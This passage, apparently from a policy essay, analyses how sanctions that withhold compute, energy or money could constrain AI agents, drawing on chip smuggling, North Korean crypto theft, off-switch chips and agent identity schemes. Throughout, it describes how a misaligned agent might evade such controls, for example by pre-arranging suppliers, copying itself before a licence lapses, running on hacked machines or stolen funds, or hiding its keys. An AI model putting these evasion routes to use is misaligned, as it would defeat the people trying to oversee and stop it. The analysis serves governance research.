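Few sanctions stop all trade even between the sender and the target. Felbermayr and colleagues found in their 2024 survey that complete trade embargoes affected 3% of country pairs in the early 1990s but have affected less than 0.1% since 2003. Third countries that don't join the sanction can sell the target whatever they like.

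The political scientist Bryan Early calls this sanctions busting. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), he found that American sanctions were less likely to succeed when third countries traded heavily with the target or gave it aid. Some did so for political reasons, as when the Soviet Union supported Cuba. Others, including American allies, did so for profit.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European exports to Russia fell sharply, while exports to some of its neighbours rose much faster than local demand could explain. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan grew roughly tenfold from 2021 to 2023. Traders took a margin for sending many of these goods on to Russia, and this trade replaced only part of what Russia had lost.

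The classic example of a home-made substitute is the fuel that Germany, which had little oil, made from coal. By early 1944 its synthetic fuel plants supplied about half of its petroleum and more than 90% of its aviation fuel, at several times the cost of imported oil. But the plants were large and could not be moved, which made them vulnerable to bombing. Allied raids cut their output by more than 90% between May and September 1944. South Africa also made fuel from coal under apartheid, when many oil producers refused to sell to it.

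Russia and Iran sell much of their oil through a fleet of old tankers with obscure owners, often in breach of Western sanctions. Buyers expect a discount for the trouble and the legal risk. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, its main export crude sold for within a few dollars of Brent, the North Sea benchmark. At times in 2022 and early 2023, it sold for over $30 a barrel less than Brent, a discount of roughly a third. The gap later narrowed as buyers and shippers got used to the trade. Russia kept selling oil throughout, but earned less for it.

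### North Korea's thefts

North Korea can earn very little from legal trade and has turned to theft to replace some of the lost income. Felbermayr and colleagues list it among the few targets that nearly every other country sanctions. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* describes growing concern among US officials that the country relies on cybercrime to evade sanctions and obtain foreign currency.

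On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, within minutes. Two days later, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (ABC News, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, 2026). The FBI named a group called TraderTraitor, which had stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate that suspected North Korean hacks caused more than $13 billion in losses between 2021 and 2026.

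Stolen money replaces export earnings, but North Korea still has to find someone willing to sell it what it wants. Governments and companies can also freeze much of the money. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that they had frozen more than $2.7 billion of the Binance funds, or about 43%, by 12 November. A researcher who tracks the group told Greig that it quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. Launderers who expected to lose 43% would pay at most $57 for every $100 of stolen funds. So freezes can reduce what North Korea earns from its next theft even if the launderers bear the loss this time.

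Sanctions can do little to deter North Korea's thefts because it has few further penalties to fear. An AI agent that had already lost its legal income would be in a similar position.

### Smuggled AI chips

The American limits on chip exports to China are the best-documented attempt to withhold compute, though they target a state and its companies rather than AI systems. Smugglers have got around them on a large scale. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 China had received smuggled chips with the processing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a third of its AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

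Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that smugglers had diverted according to prosecutors and journalists, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and got about 700,000.

The two results are reassuringly close, but both rest on guesses. The first assumes that investigators had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers any share from 10% to 80% plausible. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 169,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates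 were independent.

The *evasion markup* is the extra price, in per cent, that a target pays to get a withheld resource by other routes. Epoch AI says smuggled chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a markup of 50% to 100%. In June 2026, TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that black-market prices had more than doubled. Six months earlier, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips had cost 4 million yuan, a little under $600,000. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by late November dealers in China were openly asking up to $3.4 million for B300 servers, five to six times the American price, or a markup of 400% to 500%.

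Enforcement probably caused part of the price increase. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links the rise in June to arrests and a freeze at customs. Demand was also growing, so the price alone cannot show how much harder smuggling had become, but buyers would not pay five times the normal price for B300s they could still get easily.

### How Chinese developers adapted

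Besides smuggling banned chips, Chinese companies could rent them in data centres abroad. Epoch AI's estimate excludes this rented compute. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes the US rule that closed this route in November 2026. Nvidia also set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

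Closing one route sent buyers to another. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that GPU Mart, a reseller, credited the rule with a surge in B300 sales. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. A black market that serves one target can serve others at little extra cost, in principle including an AI system.

Other buyers settled for worse chips. James found them adapting gaming chips for AI work and bidding up the price of older hardware. Servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

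China's own chips are a much weaker substitute than German synthetic fuel was. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used deliberately generous assumptions to forecast production by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. It still found that Huawei's chips would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

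Developers can also reduce the compute they need through distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. This costs less than training from scratch. Just Security describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading models for this purpose, but cautions that outsiders cannot easily measure how much such a campaign improves the new model. Any gain depends on continued access to another developer's model, which that developer can also try to withhold.

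Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that chip controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The Council on Foreign Relations wants to keep the controls, arguing that China's chip shortage will get worse. Both can be right, because the controls have failed to keep the chips out of China but have made compute scarcer and more expensive there.

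### The trading agent under a leaky embargo

An embargo that the target can evade works like a tax, because the target can still get the embargoed resource and never has to lose more than the extra price. If the trading agent spends *c* a month on compute and the evasion markup is *m*, the embargo can cost it at most *mc* a month, however severe the sender meant it to be.

Suppose every large cloud company refuses to serve the agent, and it finds a small supplier that charges 60% more. Its compute bill rises from $10,000 to $16,000 a month. Its revenue is $14,000 a month, so a $4,000 monthly profit becomes a $2,000 loss, and its $50,000 reserve lasts 25 months. The table shows how its finances change with the markup.

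| Evasion markup | Monthly compute bill | Monthly result | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12,000 | +$2,000 | Indefinitely |
| 40% | $14,000 | $0 | Indefinitely |
| 60% | $16,000 | −$2,000 | 25 months |
| 100% | $20,000 | −$6,000 | About 8 months |
| 400% | $50,000 | −$36,000 | About 6 weeks |

A 100% markup, the top of Epoch AI's range, would therefore exhaust the agent's reserve in eight months, and a 400% markup, like the one on B300 servers in November 2026, would exhaust it in about six weeks. The comparison is rough because the agent rents its compute, and the rent also covers electricity, buildings and staff. If chips made up half the rent, a 400% markup on chips would raise the rent by 200%.

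The agent can lose less than *mc* by using less compute. Suppose the least valuable 40% of its compute brings in $5,000 a month. That compute was worth buying when it cost $4,000, but not at the new price of $6,400. If the agent gives it up, the agent takes in $9,000 and pays $9,600, so it loses $600 a month instead of $2,000, and the reserve lasts almost seven years.

The markup also limits what a sender can deter. Suppose false reviews would bring the agent another $6,000 a month, but the cloud companies would certainly find out and cut it off for good. With the reviews, the agent takes in $20,000 and pays its new supplier $16,000, which leaves $4,000, the same as it would earn by staying honest. At any markup below 60%, it would earn more by posting the reviews and accepting the embargo.

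The evasion markup differs from a tax because it goes to smugglers, who can spend it on more smuggling, rather than to the government. In January 2026, the United States replaced one chip ban with something closer to a real tax. It began to allow sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but required the chips to pass through an American testing laboratory so that it could charge a 25% tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could buy almost a million H200s under this policy. A legal route at 25% takes business from smugglers, but it also caps the cost that the sanctioning country can impose through that chip.

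The second difference is that people facing a tax and countries under an embargo can keep functioning while they look for a way around it. A country may suffer shortages for a year, but its officials can still look for suppliers. An agent with no compute cannot, so a supplier that charges 60% more is no use to it unless the agent, or someone acting for it, made arrangements before the cut-off.

### Falling costs and the RAND model

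The table assumes that prices stay the same, but the cost of a given AI capability tends to fall. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, models how this affects controls that keep dangerous capabilities away from people who might misuse them. In the model, each actor compares a capability's value to it with the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to reproduce. More actors then find it worth having, and the authorities have to keep it from all those they do not trust. Enforcement gets more expensive and may eventually cost more than the authorities can sustain, even if the rules never change.

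An illustration with invented numbers shows what a markup can achieve in such a world. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce and the cost halves every year. Ten organisations would pay $100 million for it, 20 would pay $50 million and 40 would pay $25 million. Without controls, the number that would buy it doubles every year. Controls that add 60% raise the initial cost to $160 million, which takes about eight months to fall back to $100 million. Every later group of buyers also arrives eight months late. A markup of 400% would delay them by 2.3 years. The general formula for the delay is

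halving time × log₂(1 + *m*),

with *m* written as a fraction, so that 60% is 0.6. The delay does not grow however long the controls last. To gain more time, the sender has to keep raising the markup.

This agrees with Sytsma's conclusion that export controls and limits on cloud access can buy time but may not contain a capability permanently. Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. The time gained should go into defences and into controlling the other things someone would need to cause harm with the capability. For example, someone who used an AI model to design a weapon would still need materials to build it.

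Sytsma writes about people who want AI capabilities, but falling costs would also weaken sanctions against AI systems. If the price of compute halved, the trading agent's normal monthly bill would fall to $5,000, and a supplier with a 60% markup would charge $8,000. As long as its income did not fall too, the agent would then make $6,000 a month under the same embargo that used to leave it losing $2,000. Each organisation that becomes able to run a capable model could also host an agent that others have cut off.

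### Which routes need people

Chip smuggling depends on people to order the chips, get them across a border and install them. Epoch AI notes that all the known cases of diversion went through middlemen. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Fortune (2026) describes another case, with three alleged conspirators, as one in a growing list. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China, some through universities and South-East Asia.

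An AI system that wanted its own hardware would need similar help. This makes sanctions on it easier to enforce, because ordinary law can deter accomplices with the threat of prison. By coercing these people, a sender could keep hardware even from an AI that ignored threats. Accomplices also want payment for the risk, which adds to the markup. They can also expose one another, and Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments that nobody had noticed.

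This advantage shrinks if the accomplices live where the trade is legal. China does not forbid the sale of chips the United States has restricted, so dealers there can advertise them. A lone AI agent has no country to shelter it in this way, although a government hostile to the sender might take it in.

Other routes need fewer people or none. An agent can switch to a smaller model or drop its less valuable work without anyone's help. It might also steal money or run on computers it had broken into. The Binance case suggests that software can do much of the laundering after a theft. A co-founder of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, thought the laundering was probably automated, with human oversight and no AI agent. People still bore the risk that someone would freeze the money. An agent that only wanted to run on stolen compute would not need launderers, because it would have nothing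 to sell.

An AI agent's small purchases also make sanctions easier to evade. China needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and large orders attract attention. One broker's $120 million order led Nvidia to send staff to inspect the installation. The trading agent spends $10,000 a month, which could pass for an ordinary customer's bill. Its supplier might charge the normal price without knowing that other companies had cut the agent off, or even that the customer was an AI system. The threat of prison would not deter such a supplier, because it would not know it had a reason to refuse the customer.

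## Compute, energy and money compared as things to withhold

A small cloud company could serve the trading agent without noticing anything odd, because one customer's computing looks much like another's. A bank would at least have a name on the account, while an electricity company would see only the building's total usage. The choice of resource therefore affects both how precisely a sender can target a sanction and how much it hurts.

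| | Compute | Energy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many suppliers are there? | One company makes most advanced AI chips, but many rent them out | Often one utility per site, but thousands worldwide | Many banks, a few big stablecoin issuers, and no issuer for bitcoin |
| Can the target store it? | Rented time, no; its own chips, for years | Minutes in batteries, a day or two in diesel | Indefinitely |
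| Can anyone trace its use? | To a customer, seldom to an agent | To a building | To an account holder or a wallet address |
| How fast does a cut-off bite? | At once for a rental; over years for a ban on chip sales | Minutes to days | When the next bill is due |
| Who else does it hit? | Few people, if the sender ends one rental | Everyone who uses the site | The account's owner and creditors |

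### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control AI chips more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, because chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few companies can make them.

A large collection of chips is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is about as much as 20,000 American homes. It needs permits, power lines and a building that satellites can photograph. The world had only around 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts in 2023. But a government that finds a data centre still needs the owner's help to learn which models run there.

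Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A published model file isn't excludable, since deleting the original doesn't delete the copies. Hackers can run programs on someone else's chips, but the owner can expel them after noticing the intrusion.

Unlike talent or ideas, compute can also be rationed, because it is easy to count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second. A sender can set a numerical limit or halve the supply instead of ending it, as a graduated sanction requires.

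Leverage depends most on whether the supply chain has a *chokepoint*, a supplier (or a group acting as one) that the target cannot bypass. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips above 90%. That figure now overstates Nvidia's position in AI, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's. Manufacturing remains more concentrated than design. TSMC makes the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

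The market for renting chips is much less concentrated. Synergy Research Group put Amazon, Microsoft and Google's shares of the cloud market at 29%, 20% and 13% in the third quarter of 2025, which leaves more than a third to smaller firms, many of which could fill a $10,000 order. So the companies that could stop the trading agent today are numerous. The few at the top of the supply chain can act only slowly, because the chips TSMC has already made would keep working for years even if it stopped production tomorrow.

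### Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one

Sastry and colleagues estimate that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Some newer models need fewer chips for both training and running. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in 2024, and a single server with eight newer chips can run it.

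The trading agent is smaller still by the standards of compute regulation. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $10,000 a month pays for about seven running day and night. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵, so the threshold was about 100,000 chips, or 14,000 times what the agent uses.

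A threshold of seven chips would cover the agent, but also many universities and small firms. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance, partly to protect privacy. They also concede that individual copies of a model are extremely difficult to detect. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that 90% of its AI workload was running trained models, so one more copy would look like nearly all the other AI work there.

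Withholding compute is a good way to limit how much an AI system can do, but it does little to reveal a system whose aims need little compute. A misaligned system confined to 200 chips could not train an advanced successor, though at 24 chips per copy it could still run eight copies of itself.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and find out whether they were training AI models (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*, 2024). The Trump and Biden administrations have both proposed such rules, but *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, was still calling for one after the House of Representatives passed a related bill in January 2026.

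That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with a gap in export law. The United States treated the sale of a chip as an export, but not the rental of time on it. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the export bureau has read its powers this way since 2009. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese customers could legally rent restricted chips, even in data centres inside the United States. The bill would give the bureau clear authority over such rentals. In July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* reported that it was still moving through Congress. The November 2026 rule has since restricted Chinese rentals of Nvidia hardware.

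These measures would do little to stop the trading agent, because its account is in the name of a real person who would pass an identity check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries, and that the checks do not cover computers on a customer's own premises. Identity checks would be more useful for sanctions if cloud companies also told one another whom they had cut off. The agent's owner could not then open a new account elsewhere under the same name.

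### Chips that need a renewed licence

A manufacturer normally loses control of a chip by selling it. Some researchers want to change this with chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. They would work as follows:

1. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, usually through the chip's owner.
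2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is a licence that works only once.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing some essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. To get around the licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

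The length of the licence determines how fast a sanction can take effect. Petrie suggests a period of days, so that a network fault does not shut down a data centre. But a chip that had just renewed a three-day licence would keep running for three days, which gives an agent time to copy itself elsewhere. The licence also belongs to a chip, not an agent, so refusing to renew it stops every customer who shares the chip.

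Controls built into chips are still a proposal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates them as low in readiness, its grade for technologies without a working prototype, and rates controls at the data centre level as high. New chip designs take years to reach the market and longer to replace the old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests it might be quicker to add licences to existing chips by updating their built-in software. Petrie warns that such a switch could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack, because it relies on a single point of failure.

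The US Congress is considering a weaker measure. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted, such as site inspections or a location signal. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

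In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that Congress might attach to its annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three such bills, but they are not yet law. If the act passes, it will help the government find smuggled chips but won't give anyone a way to switch them off. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it allows periodic inspections, which may give smugglers time to move the chips before inspectors arrive.

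### Cutting the power

An electricity company supplies a whole building and cannot tell one program inside it from another. The trading agent's seven chips would draw about 9 kilowatts, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for an eight-chip server. Cutting power to a 100-megawatt data centre to stop the agent would also stop enough computing to run about 11,000 others like it. Nobody would believe a threat to do this over false reviews, because carrying it out would harm people far more than the reviews do, so the threat fails Thompson's credibility condition.

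The data centre's own staff can cut power more precisely, by switching off a single rack of servers. This amounts to withholding compute, which would normally be simpler to do by ending the rental. Physical control of the power matters when the software can no longer be trusted, for instance because an AI system has taken over the programs that manage the site. A person can open a circuit breaker by hand without relying on those programs.

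Withholding energy is therefore better for stopping AI systems from running than for putting pressure on one agent. A power cut makes most sense when a dangerous system occupies most of a site, or when leaving that system on would be worse than shutting down everyone at the site.

A power cut by the utility may not stop a data centre quickly. Data centres have batteries that last for minutes, long enough to start diesel generators, which often have fuel for a day or two. To stop the site sooner, the sender needs the operator to turn off the backup power as well.

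Some data centres also generate their own power, mostly because a grid connection can take years. Elon Musk's xAI installed dozens of gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. The developer of a Texas site for OpenAI's Stargate project obtained permits for a gas plant of about 360 megawatts. By 2026, plans for large American data centres commonly included on-site plants like these.

On-site generation takes leverage away from the utility, but other people may still be able to cut the power. Gas turbines burn too much fuel to run for long on what a site can store, so the pipeline company can stop them by cutting off the gas. Solar panels with large batteries would be harder to cut off because they need no fuel deliveries. In either case, the operator can still disconnect the chips. The risk for a sender is that the operator refuses or has lost control of the site.

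### Money that someone can freeze

When the trading agent keeps its reserve with a payment company, the money is an entry in the company's records, and the company can freeze it by refusing to carry out the agent's instructions. Much the same is true of a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. The holder can send the token without a bank, but the big issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any address. In November 2023, Tether froze $225 million that investigators had linked to a fraud and human-trafficking ring.

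Bitcoin has no issuer, and its network accepts any transaction validly signed with the holder's private key, a long secret number, so nobody can freeze a wallet if the holder controls the key. Whoever imposes the sanction can take the money only by obtaining the key, as the FBI did in 2021 when it recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to hackers.

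This difference affects how much victims of theft recover. In the Binance case, exchanges and authorities froze about 43% of the money. Two months after the Bybit theft, that exchange's chief executive reported that less than 4% had been frozen. Those thieves had taken mostly ether, which also has no issuer, and had exchanged most of it for bitcoin. Investigators could still trace about two thirds of the money at that point, but they could not stop it from moving.

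A person can memorise a private key or lock it in a safe, but an AI agent must keep its key somewhere its software can read. This is often a rented server, where the cloud company could copy the key or cut the agent off from it. Holding bitcoin protects the agent from its bank but not from whoever controls its computer, unless it uses hardware designed to hide data from the hardware's owner.

Bitcoin that nobody can freeze would not keep an agent running if every cloud company refused its business. Conversely, freezing an agent's money may have little effect if it has already paid for a year of compute. Surprise matters most for a freeze, because money is the easiest of the three resources to move in advance.

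Legal authority to freeze money may also depend on who owns it. In 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from and runs on programs that nobody can change. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that these programs were not anyone's property, so the law behind the sanctions did not cover them. The ruling concerned simple programs, but a court could face a similar question about an AI agent whose wallet has no human owner.

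### Mohseni's chokepoint result

Even an essential resource gives a supplier little leverage if others sell the same thing. Mohseni (2026) proves this in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, using a bargaining model in which several identical groups of people can supply something an AI needs. Each group names the payoff it wants in return, and the AI buys from the group that asks for least. In the model, every group ends up with only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get if bargaining failed.

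Suppose a supply of chips is worth 10 to the AI, and each supplier gets 2 if it makes no deal. A single supplier could ask for nearly 10. With two suppliers, if one asks for 6, the other can win the business by asking for 5, the first can then ask for 4, and so on. Neither will go below 2, because it would do better with no deal. But as long as the price is above 2, the loser can gain by slightly undercutting the winner. So the price falls to 2, however badly the AI needs the chips.

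Suppliers can also ask for good behaviour, and competition can likewise reduce how much of it they ask for. If one cloud company insists on honest reviews, complying costs the trading agent $6,000 a month, so a rival without that requirement will win a customer worth $10,000 a month.

Mohseni assumes that suppliers are identical and that each can meet the AI's whole demand. Real suppliers are sometimes short of chips, and a supplier with no spare capacity cannot undercut its competitors. A law could also make it expensive for every supplier to serve an agent that another had cut off for misconduct. Shortages and such a law would both restore some leverage by making it harder for the agent to go elsewhere, which is consistent with Mohseni's conclusion that leverage requires a chokepoint. A coalition of suppliers that jointly control the resource can be a chokepoint.

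### Getting suppliers to act together

A coalition withholding compute from an agent fails if even one member defects. If 20 cloud companies agreed to refuse an agent and each had a 95% chance of keeping its word, all 20 would do so only 36% of the time, assuming their decisions were independent. A company also gains the most from defecting when all the others refuse, because it can then charge the agent more.

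The political scientist Lisa Martin studied the same problem among states in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992). She found that other countries were more likely to join a sanction when the leading sender accepted substantial costs itself, and when an international institution supported the sanction. Accepting costs makes the leader's commitment believable. Members that abandon the sanction risk losing cooperation they need from the institution on other matters.

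Two of Martin's cases from the early 1980s illustrate this. Britain persuaded the rest of the European Community to ban imports from Argentina during the Falklands War. When support weakened, Britain could bargain over the Community's budget and farm prices to keep most members in the ban. The United States failed to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. It had recently lifted its own embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, so it was asking its allies for a sacrifice it would not make itself. They refused, and it gave up within a year.

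A large cloud company that wanted others to refuse misbehaving agents would therefore do well to turn away some of its own profitable customers first. It would also need an outside institution, partly because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing among themselves to boycott a customer. Compute has no equivalent of the list that the US Treasury publishes for banks, which names people and organisations whose assets American banks must freeze and has included cryptocurrency addresses since 2018. The government can fine any bank that ignores the list, so no bank has to trust its competitors to comply.

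Large demands need the widest coalitions, as Hufbauer and colleagues' data suggested. If a demand threatened an AI system's survival, a coalition might be easier to organise further up the supply chain, where TSMC and a few chip designers could refuse to supply any cloud company that did not take part.

### Who would hold the switch

The concentration that creates leverage over AI systems also gives a few people power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues list this among the main risks of governing AI through compute. Mohseni stresses that leverage belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint, and that others benefit only if those in control treat them well.

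In a computed example in Mohseni's paper, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, and this group could fare much better than everyone else. The AI's independence runs from 0, where it can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it does not need them. Its alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare, also runs from 0 to 1. Even with an alignment of 0, the small group stays better off than before AI until independence reaches 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to be better off than before AI when independence is only 0.5.

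These numbers depend on Mohseni's assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power than the small group and more to lose in a conflict. If the two groups were equal in both respects, the majority would need no alignment at 0.5 either. The assumptions are plausible, though, because people who control nothing scarce are easy to replace.

Chips that need a licence to run would make the problem unusually stark, because whoever held the signing keys could shut down the chips used by a country's hospitals or a competitor's researchers as easily as those running a misaligned agent. A thief who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests dividing the authority to sign licences so that several independent parties must agree to each one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also considers a licence that any one of several governments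 could issue.

Suppose five governments hold keys. If a chip needs only one approval to run, it stops only when all five refuse. No government could then shut down another's industry, but a misaligned AI system would need only one government's help, as in Mohseni's model of competing suppliers. If a chip needs all five approvals, any one government could stop every chip in the world and demand something unrelated to AI for turning them back on. If it needs three, the arrangement would withstand two governments that refused everyone, or two that approved everyone, but any three acting together could cut off the other two.

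## Identifying whom to sanction among copied and delegated agents

Whoever can shut off AI systems still has to decide which one to shut off. This is easy when one agent runs on one server, but much harder in the story about home internet that opens Arbel and colleagues' paper. The agent's seventeen copies bring in GPT agents and some small Qwen agents, which consult an outside mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the house because an AI system had committed a crime by entering default passwords and connecting the household to a defence contractor's network. The logs show that something identifying itself as a build of Claude approved the connection, but nobody can find it, and the Qwen agents stopped running long ago.

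Suppose investigators find that one of an agent's seventeen copies committed the offense, and that the agent deleted that copy afterward. Whoever imposes the sanctions could choose among five targets.

| Target | What the sanction could deter | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | An instance that expects to keep running | One that has already gone |
| All the agent's copies | Copies that share a goal | The other companies' agents |
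| The model | Its developer, and perhaps its other instances | Downloaded copies on other people's chips |
| The account | Any agent that needs the money in it | Agents that somebody else pays for |
| The owner | A person who could have prevented the harm | Harm that nobody could foresee |

Sanctioning the instance comes too late if copies start and finish within minutes. Suspending the model would stop millions of unrelated conversations, so few agents would believe a threat to do so over one break-in. The owner accepted the offer by tapping "Yes" on a phone and then walked away, so a fine might only teach people not to accept such offers. Sanctioning the account looks most promising because the account outlasts the copies, but the mapping service and the Qwens may have been spending somebody else's money.

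### Thin identity and AI identifiers

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems, one of which is *thin identity*, or connecting each action of an AI system to a responsible person. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are, but starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity. Even careful users would prefer untraceable agents, because a traceable one exposes them to lawsuits.

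Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose a partial remedy. Each instance would have a unique identifier, with information such as its safety record and the company running it, and links to the instance that created it and any instances it created. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents with several AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the user.

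Existing credentials would not show these links. A website can cancel the digital key that an agent uses there, but the agent can go to another website, which cannot recognise it. An ID that worked across services would make sanctions more precise. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such an ID to the number that an operating system gives each running program, which lets the system limit one program's resources without stopping the rest. But in the scam case, Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably have traced the calls through internet providers, so the IDs might only have saved time.

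IDs also let an attacker frame another agent, for example by attaching its ID to a spam campaign so that it gets cut off. Digital signatures make this harder, but thieves can steal signing keys. A user can break the link between two instances by manually copying the text of one conversation into a new one. People who run a model themselves have no AI company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and telephone companies could require IDs for large payments or for contacting people, and slow down agents that have none.

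Some tools for identifying agents existed by 2026. Visa published a protocol in October 2025 that lets an approved shopping agent sign its requests, so that a shop can tell it from a hostile bot. Microsoft offers companies a directory in which each of their agents has its own identity. Both systems help a business recognise an agent it is dealing with, but neither provides a public record of which instance created which, and an investigator would need that record to work out which copies to sanction.

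### Thick identity

Finding the responsible person is not always enough. Arbel and colleagues imagine a legal system in which a Wal-Mart employee commits murder and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have had no way of knowing what the employee planned, but the employee could easily have prevented the murder. An AI agent's owner is often in Wal-Mart's position. Owners may also live abroad or be unable to pay a fine.

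To sanction the agent itself, a sender needs what Arbel and colleagues call *thick identity*, which means picking out a lasting unit with a coherent set of goals. They explain why with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law then has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

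Copies of a model may share a goal or compete. For example, two copies with different instructions may compete if one is trying to book a traveller a flight to Istanbul and the other is trying to book the same traveller a flight to Copenhagen. Copies with identical instructions may also compete, because an agent might aim for its user to get help from anyone, or it might aim to be the one that helps. Deleting a copy with the first aim hardly sets back its goal, because another copy can finish the work, but deleting a copy with the second aim ends any chance of reaching its goal. A party imposing sanctions cannot read these goals from the model's file, and two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

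### The algorithmic corporation

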